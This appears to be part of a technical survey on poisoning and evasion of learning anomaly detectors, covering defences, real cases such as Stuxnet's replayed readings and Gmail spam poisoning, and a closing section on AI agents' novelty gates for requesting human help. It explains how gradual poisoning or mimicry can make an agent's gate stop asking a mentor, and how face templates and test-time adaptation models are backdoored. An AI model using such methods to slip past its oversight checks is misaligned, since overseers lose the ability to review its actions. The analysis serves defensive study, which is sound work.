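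A detector with a frozen reference can also miss changes that barely affect what it measures. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. A neural network predicted each reading from the previous one, and detectors compared its errors with those from 300 uncorrupted steps at the start. When the rate of corruption passed a threshold, the detection rate jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Every run had the same length, so slow corruption also stayed small, and the tests do not show whether the detectors would have caught it in longer runs.

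None of the detectors caught corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle. On one robot, the most sensitive settings could detect a steady error that grew to about 0.2 units by the end of a run, but none detected a cyclical error that reached 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors canceling out. That does not explain well why one of the detectors failed, because it compared individual prediction errors with the reference instead of averaging them. The corruption followed fixed patterns, so the tests also provide little evidence about how the detectors would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

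A softer version of the frozen reference pulls the baseline back towards a fixed point at every update. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied this method, called regularisation, against attackers who watch the detector learn and adjust their poison. In their simplest example, the baseline $\theta$ is a running average, and each new point $z$ changes it to

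$$\theta' = (1-\eta-\eta\sigma)\,\theta + \eta z$$

where $\eta$ sets how much each point counts and $\sigma$ sets how strongly the baseline is pulled back to zero. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points, all with the value $p$, and the honest points average $m$, the baseline settles around

$$\frac{\nu p + (1-\nu)m}{1+\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the poison moves the baseline half as far as it otherwise would, but the detector also adapts to only half of any lasting change in legitimate behavior.

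Bose and colleagues also derived a limit on the harm that any such attacker can do in the long run. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm when the baseline is $\theta$, and let $\lambda$ be any function of the baseline. Then

$$\text{average harm} \le \max_{\theta,\,p}\Big(\ell(\theta) + E[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

Once the process has settled, $\lambda$ has the same average before and after an update, so the last two terms cancel on average and leave only the harm. The average harm therefore cannot exceed the maximum of the whole expression. It is hard to find a $\lambda$ that makes this limit low enough to be useful, but this has been done for averages and for simple linear classifiers. Like the ceiling of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ for the centroid detector, the result assumes that honest data do not drift.

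### A vote between time slices

Another approach is to clean the training data before the detector learns from it. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed doing this by a vote. They assumed that in a long recording, any particular attack appears only for a short time. They divided 300 hours of traffic to a server into 100 three-hour slices and trained a small detector on each. These detectors then voted on whether each packet in the next 100 hours of traffic was abnormal. The researchers discarded every packet for which the share of "abnormal" votes was above a limit $V$. They trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on another 100 hours of traffic.

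If an attack appears in a share $N_p$ of the slices, the voters trained on those slices will probably accept it and the others will reject it. The vote therefore removes the attack if

$$1 - N_p > V$$

With $V = 0.35$ and equally weighted votes, an attack has to reach at least 65 of the 100 slices to survive.

The recordings, from three servers, contained real attacks on forum software. Without cleaning, Anagram learned these attacks as normal and detected none of the attack packets in the test period. After cleaning, it detected all of them. The false-positive rate rose to 0.10 percent on two servers and from 0.01 to 0.34 percent on the third, where that meant about 22 false alarms an hour. PAYL also improved, but it detected only 61 to 87 percent of the attack packets, partly because some attacks had byte frequencies similar to normal traffic. Cretu and colleagues chose the voting limit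 that gave the best detection on these recordings, so detection might be worse at a new site.

They then defeated their own defence by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned. An attacker would need to send only one packet every three hours to do this. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent, depending on the server. Its false-positive rate hardly changed, so an administrator watching the alarms would have had no reason to suspect anything.

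For the poisoning to work, the repeated packets had to have something in common. When Cretu and colleagues added 20 differently encoded samples of attack code to each slice, every voter still flagged all 100 samples in the data to be cleaned.

Slow poisoning is difficult for the vote to filter out because it lasts much longer than a slice, so it can contaminate every voter. Voters trained before the poisoning began can help reject it, but they also reject honest drift. Suppose each week's traffic trains one voter, which accepts traffic up to 20 percent above the level it learned, and traffic grows by 5 percent a week. In week 10, the voters from weeks 7 to 9 accept the new level, and those from weeks 0 to 6 reject it. A vote of all ten discards the new data by seven to three, while a vote of the latest five accepts them by three to two. Each vote gives the same result whether the growth is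 honest or an attack.

Cretu and colleagues' remedy was for each site to send the others a model of the traffic it has discarded, so that they can remove anything similar from their own training data. In tests with the three servers, this restored the detection rate to 100 percent. The quickest method roughly doubled the false-positive rate, because traffic that is abnormal at one site may be normal at another. A slower method, which took up to 33 minutes, avoided most of the increase.

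An attacker would have to poison all the sites at the same time to defeat this model sharing, which Cretu and colleagues thought would be difficult. But gradual poisoning designed for one server's baseline may never appear at the other sites, so they would have no model of it to share. A dishonest site could also cause the others to discard legitimate traffic.

### Votes with a guarantee

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, used the vote between time slices to put a provable limit on what an attack can change. They trained one model a month and let the latest 24 vote directly on each new case. An attack that began $\tau$ months ago can have changed at most the last $\tau$ models, no matter how much poison the attacker supplied. For example, if the models vote 20 to 4 for the correct answer, seven of them can change sides and the correct answer still wins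 13 to 11, so an attack that began seven months ago or less cannot have changed the result.

The same reasoning applies to a short attack that has already ended. If each model learns from one month of data, an attack that lasted $\tau$ months can have affected at most $\tau$ models. If each model learns from $n$ months, the attack can have affected up to $\tau + n - 1$ models, so overlapping training periods weaken the guarantee.

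Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories, not on intrusion detection. For a sizable share of the headlines, they could guarantee that an attack would not change the chosen category if it had begun at most 8 to 11 months earlier or had lasted at most 6 to 9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, although the best single model was right only 54 percent of the time.

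The guarantee requires reliable dates, because an attacker who could backdate poisoned data could reach older models. The three-week attack on Abilene would have reached only one or two of 24 monthly models. However, the guarantee also slows down learning from honest data. If honest behaviour changed suddenly, a two-way vote might take more than a year to accept it. An attacker active for longer than the models' combined training period could have poisoned all of them.

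### Testing new data on a trusted set

A defender can also measure what each new example does to the detector. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are common in spam. They first attacked the filter by sending spam containing most of the words used in ordinary e-mail. When the filter learned from these messages, it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. By controlling 1 percent of the training messages, the attacker could make it misclassify 36 percent of legitimate e-mail.

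The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence trains a small filter with and without the new message and compares the results on 50 messages whose labels are known. It repeats this with five random selections and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra errors. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam, although the test included only 120 ordinary messages.

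RONI failed against an attack on one particular future e-mail, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. With 300 such messages, guessing only 30 percent of the target e-mail's words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. RONI missed the attack because the messages did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the trusted set, which did not include the bid.

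Slow poisoning of an anomaly detector would probably get past RONI for the same reason, since it is meant to make one future attack look normal. Each poison point also has little effect. In a centroid detector with 1,000 points, one poison point moves the centroid by at most a thousandth of the radius, which is unlikely to change the classification of anything in the trusted set.

Testing a month's data together would reveal more of the accumulated shift. Kloft and Laskov's cap on false positives works similarly. But a trusted set of harmless examples cannot show that the detector has begun to accept an attack; the defender needs examples of the attack or something similar for that. Somebody must also keep the trusted set current as normal behaviour changes, without letting in the attacker's data.

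### Waiting, checking and rolling back

If the detector waits before learning from new data, other evidence has time to arrive, such as a signature for a new attack or a warning from another site. The wait also leaves the baseline out of date. If traffic grows 5 percent a week, a detector that waits four weeks compares today's traffic with a level that is about 18 percent too low. Waiting does not itself check the data, and a patient attacker can start earlier.

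Cretu and colleagues suggested checking suspicious packets on a shadow server, a monitored copy like the one Anagram's designers had proposed. The most thorough monitoring they considered made a server 44 times slower. They estimated that sending only the packets Anagram flagged to the copy would raise average response time by about 4 percent on two of their three servers. Their formula gives about 15 percent for the third.

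The shadow server shows what a packet does when a program processes it, which the traffic record does not. But it can recognise only certain kinds of attack, and poison need not be an attack in itself. The chaff in the Abilene experiments was just extra traffic, so a shadow server would not flag it, however long the detector waited.

A defender who discovers the poisoning later can roll back to an earlier baseline. This requires a copy from before the attack began, and that date may be hard to establish if the poisoned data looked normal at the time. Rolling back also removes everything the detector has learned from legitimate data since then, so false alarms increase.

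If a detector stores old examples for retraining, restoring its baseline is not enough, because poisoned examples left in the store can bring the problem back in the next round of training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports tests on a neural network that learned to recognise both attacks and harmless traffic. Giving false labels to 1 percent of the stored examples reduced its accuracy from 99.95 percent to 0.53 percent, which an administrator would notice at once. A hidden timing pattern in the stored examples was more dangerous because accuracy stayed above 97 percent while 95 to 100 percent of the traffic with this pattern got through. In these tests, the attackers could tamper with the store itself, which is harder than sending traffic to a server.

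### Learning only from cases a person has checked

*Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes regular labelling by experts as the main way to deal with drift. Experts label some of the new programs, often those least like the training data, and the detector retrains on them. This prevents an attacker from simply passing off malware as harmless, but poisoning is still possible even when the labels are correct.

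In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assumed that an analyst labels every new training example correctly. Their attacker adds a particular pattern of features to harmless programs and gets them into the training data, where the analyst correctly labels them harmless. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, and the attacker then adds it to malware. In tests on Android apps, adding up to 50 features got about 72 percent of malware past the classifier before poisoning and about 87 percent after it had trained on 4,000 poisoned examples.

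They also tested a defence with a second detector, which sends the 500 most unusual programs to an analyst. To succeed, malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. With some versions of the second detector, adding more poison made the attack less successful. These versions used an autoencoder, which has to tell the poisoned examples apart to reconstruct them. It therefore moved programs with the pattern away from the centre of the harmless group, which made them look more unusual. This suggests that a second detector that learns differently from the classifier can hinder an attacker, even when both learn from the same poisoned data.

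An attacker can also exploit the limited time people have to check cases. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* warns that poisoning can waste scarce labels when experts label only part of the data. *ADAPT* (2025) reduces the need for experts by letting a malware detector label new examples itself. The paper acknowledges that poisoning could reinforce the detector's mistakes and leaves defences against this to future work.

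A reviewer looking for slow poisoning of a baseline would learn more from the accumulated change than from individual examples. Someone who examines poisoned web requests one at a time may correctly judge each one harmless. The same person might well become suspicious if they saw that traffic on one route had grown by 20 percent in a month, and could ask the customers who use it why.

### Information from outside the data

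*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty the "discrimination paradox". To choose safe data to learn from, a detector must already be able to recognise attacks. The system learns continuously from provenance graphs and tries to avoid the paradox by using rules about how attacks spread. It marks certain processes as suspicious and passes the mark along the graph to whatever they affect. It stores unusual processes without a mark as examples, which help it remember new but harmless behaviour.

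In five of six DARPA recordings, no attack processes got into this store. In the sixth, which lacked records of processes starting other processes, 12 of the 1,504 stored examples came from the attack. METANOIA wrongly flagged an average of 6.7 time windows per recording, compared with 340 for continuous learning without METANOIA's additions, and it still detected 95 percent of the windows that contained attacks.

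This is good evidence that the rules help with drift, but much weaker evidence that they help against poisoning. METANOIA also trains on the current stream of data, so its baseline could be contaminated even if the store is clean. In their only direct poisoning test, Ying and colleagues put one day of attack data into the training set and reported good detection afterwards. They did not test slow poisoning. Suspicion also fades over time in their system, which might help a patient attacker.

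None of these methods separates honest drift from a close imitation of it by using the incoming data alone. They rely on other sites, trusted dates, known examples, expert rules or human judgement, or else they limit all change, honest or not:

| Defence | What it assumes | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Somebody will look for the attack in the meantime | Shift per week | Slow response to sudden honest change |
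| Frozen reference | The saved copy is clean and the measurements reveal the shift | Total shift | Eventually blocks honest drift |
| Vote to clean training data | The attack appears in few time slices | Effect of short attacks | Discards rare honest behaviour |
| Vote of dated models | Dates are reliable and the attack is recent or brief | Number of models affected | New behaviour takes months to win a vote |
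| Test on a trusted set | The set includes what the attacker wants to change | Visible damage from new data | Repeated training and upkeep of the set |
| Delayed updates | Evidence of the attack arrives in time | Learning from poison found during the delay | Outdated baseline |
| Rollback | Somebody finds the attack and has an older, clean copy | How long the damage lasts | Loses honest learning |
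| Human labels | The reviewer can recognise harmless-looking poison | Learning from wrongly labelled data | Staff time |
| Rules about how attacks spread | The attack triggers the rules and the logs are complete | Learning from marked activity | Upkeep of rules and detailed logging |

A defender can combine a frozen reference with human review. The detector learns freely up to the cap, then a person finds out what caused the accumulated change before saving a new reference. With growth of 5 percent a week and a cap of 20 percent, each quantity the detector tracks would need a review about once a month. Lowering the cap to 10 percent would leave the attacker less room between reviews but require one every two weeks.

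## Have attackers used these methods outside the laboratory?

Researchers have hidden attacks from many anomaly detectors in the laboratory and shifted the baselines of several that were still learning. To show that a real attacker did the same, an investigator has to know what the attacker intended. Some intruders deliberately imitate what a detector has learned as normal, but others look normal only because they use ordinary tools for convenience, and may never have thought about a detector. To show poisoning, the investigator needs evidence that an attacker sent data to a system in order to change what it learned.

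### Intruders who use the machine's own tools

Many intruders use the administrative programs already on the victim's machines instead of bringing their own software, a practice known as living off the land. Administrators run the same programs in their daily work, so a detector trained on that work may already classify much of what the intruder does as normal.

The best-documented example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. According to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing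 to disrupt essential services in a crisis.

Before breaking in, Volt Typhoon studied its victims, including their security measures and how their staff typically behaved. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts about abnormal account activity. Once inside, it did little except explore the network and renew its stolen passwords.

Keeping to working hours comes close to a mimicry attack, but an alert about a login at three in the morning could come from a learned profile of the user, like those in Denning's 1987 model, or from a fixed rule that an administrator wrote. The advisory's remark is consistent with either, and it gives the motive only as a possibility ("may have"). The agencies had good evidence that the group wanted to stay hidden, but not that it was trying to evade a learned baseline. The group also deleted selected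 logs, which hides an attack by removing the record of it rather than making it look normal.

Built-in tools have other advantages for an attacker. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (CISA et al., 2024) notes that using them saves the cost of developing custom tools and leaves few of the usual signs of a break-in, such as known malicious files. An intruder worried only about antivirus software would therefore also have good reason to use them. The guide attributes the practice to Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups.

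CISA's red teams, which attack organisations to test their defences, also live off the land, and defenders rarely detect them. In many of these tests, the organisation had no baseline to help its analysts recognise unusual activity, so a red team could go unnoticed without evading an anomaly detector.

### Stuxnet's replayed readings

The evidence of intent is clearer for Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, because analysts could examine its code. The earliest known version, submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

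McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe in *Stuxnet 0.5* how the program first waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. It recorded the sensor signals and began the attack only after checking, among other things, that valves had stopped opening and closing and that most pressure readings were in the expected range. Langner (2013) found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that it recorded 21 seconds of readings and replayed them in a loop. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms would have received these normal readings while the real pressure rose. Symantec, which published *Stuxnet 0.5*, concluded that the replay was meant to keep the operators unaware.

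Stuxnet deliberately imitated normal behaviour by replaying recorded readings. In the mimicry attacks of 2002, Wagner and Soto had to find harmful system calls that the baseline would accept, whereas Stuxnet's designers left the harmful actions as they were and falsified the readings that would have revealed them. Such a replay can fool a learned baseline, a fixed limit or a human operator, as long as the recording looks normal.

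The 21-second recording could have repeated more than 300 times during one stage of the attack, which could last about two hours. Real sensor readings vary slightly, so a detector that compared successive stretches of data could have flagged the exact repetition. There is no public evidence that Natanz had such a detector, and the pressure controllers that Langner described acted on fixed limits.

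The attackers also seem to have hidden the damage among ordinary failures. Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that the plant had a system for isolating faulty ones while the rest kept running. Destroying hundreds at once would have led engineers to the cause fairly easily. Langner thought the program was more likely meant to wear the centrifuges out early than to destroy them at once, because it monitored them closely during the attack. A gradual rise in breakdowns would have been hard to distinguish from the plant's usual failures.

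Langner showed that the later version of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. This version changed the centrifuges' speed. It suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the normal values from before the attack. The attackers may have counted on this side effect. They probably saw no need to forge a recording, because the speed is constant in normal operation.

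Nobody outside the operation knows whether the replay succeeded. Langner pointed out that there was no information on how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues took the later change of method as a sign that the valve attack had not completely achieved its goals.

### Spammers against Gmail

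Spam filters provide the clearest public evidence of poisoning. Google says Gmail's filter uses machine learning that relies on user feedback, which anyone can provide by opening an account.

Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The groups almost certainly meant to mislead the filter, since few people would have an innocent reason to report spam in bulk as legitimate. The effect is much less clear, because Bursztein did not say how far the filter shifted or how much extra spam got through.

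The spammers gave false labels to Gmail's filter, which learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector learns its baseline without such labels, so attackers can't poison it this way. The Gmail campaigns were also large enough for Google to notice, so the count may have missed slower ones.

Spammers have also tried evasion. One hid the names of reputable websites in a part of the message that Gmail did not display, apparently to make the message look more trustworthy to the learned filter. This is the same idea as padding an attack with no-ops.

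Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. This puts a cap on the attacker's share, $\nu$. For a centroid detector, a cap of 5 percent would hold the average displacement to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.053$$

radii, slightly less than the 0.058 needed for the nearest of the web exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested. But one attacker may control many accounts. Bursztein acknowledged that limits on what each account or address can do had encouraged a black market in both.

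Two further recommendations were to compare each new version of the filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and to release the new version only if it correctly classified a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. A patient attacker could pass the comparison by changing the filter only slightly from one version to the next, and the fixed set has the same gap as the trusted set in the RONI defence.

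### Why poisoning of an intrusion detector would be hard to notice

No public report confirms that an attacker has poisoned an intrusion detector's baseline, but successful poisoning would leave little evidence. The poisoned data raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to examine it when it arrives, and the organisation may have deleted the data by the time it discovers the intrusion. The intrusion itself looks like any other attack that the detector missed. To prove poisoning, an investigator would need old copies of the baseline and the data used to build it, and would have to rule out legitimate changes in activity. If the intruder has been in the network for five years and has deleted logs, as Volt Typhoon did, much of this evidence may be gone.

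Google was in a better position to notice than the administrator of an intrusion detection system. If spam gets past Gmail's filter, many recipients will report it, and a sudden flood of reports that it isn't spam stands out. An administrator receives no comparable reports from users about an intrusion that raised no alarm.

An intruder can also contaminate a baseline without trying to. CISA and its partners advise organisations to establish and continuously maintain baselines of network and user activity. If an organisation starts doing this while an intruder is inside, the detector may learn some of the intruder's behaviour as normal. Cretu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the laboratory when they trained Anagram on traffic that already contained attacks. Accidental contamination affects the detector in the same way as deliberate poisoning, but it would leave no evidence of intent.

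### Too few detectors to attack

There may also be no confirmed cases because few organisations had a learning detector to poison. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers had studied anomaly detection extensively but that hardly anyone used it on working networks. They argued that intrusion detection is harder than the problems on which machine learning had succeeded.

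They wrote that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding something new. A spam filter can learn from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity. In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's filtering, Taylor and Fingal (2007) had already called the fight against spam a success story for machine learning.

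Mistakes are also expensive in intrusion detection. Let $p$ be the share of events that belong to an attack, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of them part of an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and flags 0.1 percent of harmless events raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Somebody has to check every alarm, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

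An administrator has to work out whether each alarm indicates an attack, because a detector can report only that something is unusual. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. Normal traffic varies so much that many unusual events are harmless. Researchers also had little public data on which to train and test their detectors.

Sommer and Paxson did not consider evasion the most urgent problem, because exploiting the details of a learned detector takes time and expertise, and most attackers broke into whatever systems they found vulnerable. By this reasoning, mimicry and poisoning would be rare even where a detector was in use, unless the target was worth the effort.

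Some organisations have since used anomaly detection successfully. When the price of bitcoin rose sharply in late 2017, criminals began using Google's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency at other people's expense. Bursztein reported that an anomaly detector helped curb this, because mining uses a machine's resources very differently from customers' usual work. Miners could have avoided detection by mining less, but they would have earned less.

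In 2024, CISA and its partners still found that many organisations lacked baselines. Those that had detection tools often had not adjusted them, so analysts received more alerts than they could handle. Automated maintenance programs also frequently did things that looked suspicious, and security staff often worked separately from the IT staff who could have told them what was normal. Sommer and Paxson described much the same difficulties with false alarms and interpretation.

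The guide recommends software that learns how users normally behave and compares logs with those patterns, so the technology has moved beyond research. The guide's findings show that weak or missing baselines are common, but they come from investigations of break-ins, red-team tests and work with industry rather than a survey, so they don't show what share of organisations use an anomaly detector.

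The limited use of anomaly-based intrusion detectors would explain why no poisoning of them has been confirmed, even if poisoning were easy. The attacks on Gmail support this explanation, since spammers did try to poison a learning spam filter that kept them from reaching a huge number of potential victims. Attackers would probably take more interest in poisoning intrusion detectors if these became a similar obstacle.

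### Whether AI has made blending in cheaper

By November 2026, CISA had responded to many intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), attackers can work faster and reach more organisations with these tools, but they still use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities.

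Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly considered AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The title of its advice on defending against attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), also suggests that AI speeds up attacks. These findings concern attacks in general and do not show whether AI has made it easier to blend in with a victim's normal activity.

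The evidence is also very recent. As late as September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that cyberattacks had not risen at a rate comparable to the record number of software fixes.

CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal behaviour. Intruders who show these signs are much noisier than Volt Typhoon, and a detector like pH, which slowed programs down when anomalies came in bursts, might hinder them. But investigators are also more likely to find noisy intrusions than quiet ones. An attacker who used AI to study a victim's habits and patiently imitate them would show few of these signs. Programs such as NetMasquerade have automated that kind of imitation for network traffic in the laboratory.

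## What follows for an AI agent that asks for help when an input looks unfamiliar?

An AI agent that works largely on its own, for example by paying invoices or answering customers, will sometimes meet a situation unlike anything it has handled before. One precaution is a novelty gate, a component that makes the agent stop and ask for help when an input looks unlike those it knows. The gate gives each input $x$ a novelty score $s(x)$, such as its distance from the nearest familiar input, and the agent asks if

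$$s(x) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The mentor is the person or trusted system that answers. If the agent keeps updating its idea of the familiar, its gate has the same parts as an anomaly detector that keeps learning:

| Intrusion detector | Novelty gate |
|---|---|
| Baseline of normal behaviour | Record of familiar inputs |
| Anomaly score and threshold | Novelty score and threshold |
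| Alarm to an administrator | Request to a mentor |
| False positive | Request about something the agent could have handled |
| False negative | Harmful action taken without asking |
| Drift | New kinds of legitimate work |

The intrusion detector's score and the agent's score both measure how closely an input resembles past data, not whether it is harmful. The agent's score also doesn't measure whether the agent can handle the input. An agent may know exactly how to pay an invoice in a new currency but still have to ask for help because the currency is unfamiliar. If it has already paid a hundred forged invoices and nobody noticed, the next forgery looks familiar, so the agent may pay it without asking.

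### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices and its gate checks only the amount. Familiar invoices average €100, and the gate works like a centroid detector with a radius of €50. The agent handles anything from €50 to €150 by itself and asks about the rest. It learns from every invoice, including those it asks about. Nine in ten invoices come from the firm's own purchasing system, and the rest arrive by e-mail from outside.

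If one attacker sends all the outside invoices, the attacker's share $\nu$ is 10 percent. The centroid's average displacement is then at most $\nu/(1-\nu)$, which is 0.11 radii or about €5.60, so the largest invoice the agent pays without asking rises to at most about €156. If half the invoices come from outside, the centroid can move by up to 1 radius on average, and the largest invoice paid without asking can reach €200. To get a €400 invoice paid without the agent asking, the attacker would have to move the centroid by 5 radii, which requires sending five-sixths of the invoices the agent learns from.

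The ceiling holds only because the agent also learns from the honest invoices it asks about. It gives no protection against mimicry, since an attacker can skip the poisoning and send forged invoices for €150 each.

### Face templates that update themselves

A device that recognises its owner's face makes a similar decision. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the device accepts the face if those numbers are close enough to a stored set of the owner's samples, called a template. Some systems add accepted faces to the template to keep up with beards, ageing and new glasses.

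Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, used these updates to make a system accept an attacker as well as the owner. The attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern that moves the network's output towards the owner's template. Each time the system accepts the disguised face and adds it to the template, a weaker disguise is enough for the next attempt, until the attacker needs no glasses.

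They simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim by editing photos, rather than by printing the glasses. Each template started with ten samples. The attacker knew the network and had one photo of the victim, but could not see the template. An attack counted as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. For a network called FaceNet, the success rate depended heavily on how the system measured likeness:

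| Measure of likeness | After 1 poison sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Distance from the average, recent samples count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance from the nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Giving recent samples more weight helps the attacker for the same reason that forgetting old data does in a centroid detector. The nearest-sample rule is weaker still, because one accepted point makes everything around it familiar, and honest samples elsewhere do not undo this. If the invoice agent used this rule with a threshold of €50 and knew only invoices of about €100, an attacker could send invoices for €150, €200, €250, €300 and €350, and the agent would then pay one for €400 without asking. The attack takes six invoices, however many honest ones arrive in between.

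A ten-sample template is also very small. Under the growth law for a detector that keeps all its data, ten poison samples can move a ten-sample average by at most 0.67 radii. This was enough for 77 percent of the attackers. With 1,000 samples in the template, the same shift would take about 950 poison samples.

The attack barely changed how often the system rejected its owner or accepted strangers. Lovisotto and colleagues pointed out that a cap on false positives, like Kloft and Laskov's, would therefore have done little to stop it. Attackers who had to calculate the disguise on a different network succeeded much less often, between 5 and 30 percent of the time after ten samples.

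Their own defence looks at the direction of successive updates. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the template's average and the $i$th new sample. The system calculates

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when two successive samples lie in the same direction from the average. Poison samples tend to do this because they all lead towards the attacker's face. For FaceNet, a threshold that missed 7.7 percent of poisonous pairs also flagged 7.7 percent of honest ones. Over 99 percent of attacks triggered the check by the second poison sample.

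Some legitimate changes also have a consistent direction. For photos with glasses or sunglasses, the error rate was 14.3 percent. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the check, for example by alternating between directions. The check also needs two samples, but under the nearest-sample rule 40 percent of attackers had succeeded after one.

A system can ask for separate proof of identity instead of relying on likeness. Lovisotto and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft's Windows Hello, which required a PIN or password before it updated a template. This means asking for help with every update, although the owner can answer in a few seconds.

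### Models that adapt to what they classify

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself during use, whereas only the template changed in the face-recognition tests. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photos may do badly in fog, so the system adjusts the network using the foggy images it receives, without the correct labels.

A widely used method, TENT, reduces the entropy of the network's predictions. If the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

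$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Two classes with equal probabilities have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. TENT minimizes entropy, so it makes the network more confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones.

Many of these methods also rescale the network's internal values using the average of the current batch of images, so one user's images can affect how the network processes another's. Suppose an internal value is 10 for each of 19 images from honest users, and an attacker adds a twentieth image for which it is 110. The batch average rises from 10 to 15, which puts the other 19 images below average.

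Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to exploit this. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted photos, they supplied 5 percent of a batch and made the model give a chosen wrong label to someone else's image, without altering that image, in over 92 percent of attempts. Unusually, their attacker knew the model's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch.

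Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, removed these advantages. Their attacker knew only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own queries, but supplied half of all the images. They measured the error rate on other users' images from CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures:

| Method | Error without attack | Error under the most damaging attack |
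|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

The original model, which never adapts, had an error rate of 43.8 percent. TENT did much worse than that when poisoned, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. CoTTA uses a slowly moving average of the network's parameters, and ROID keeps mixing in the original parameters. Su and colleagues concluded that earlier work might have overstated the danger.

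EATA and SAR learn only from images on which the network's predictions have low entropy. This filter is a novelty gate for learning, since it keeps out inputs that confuse the network. When Su and colleagues added such a filter to simple entropy minimisation, the error rate under an attack with high-entropy images fell from 73.9 to 35.9 percent. Under an attack with low-entropy images, it fell only from 54.1 to 46.2 percent. Also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image brought both error rates below 25 percent.

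A later attack was harder to notice. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), Nguyen and Nguyen tried to make the model misclassify only images with a chosen mark, such as a small patch, and classify all others as usual. With one kind of mark on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 90 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the adaptation method. EATA and SAR did not stop it, because the attacker's images had even lower entropy than benign ones.

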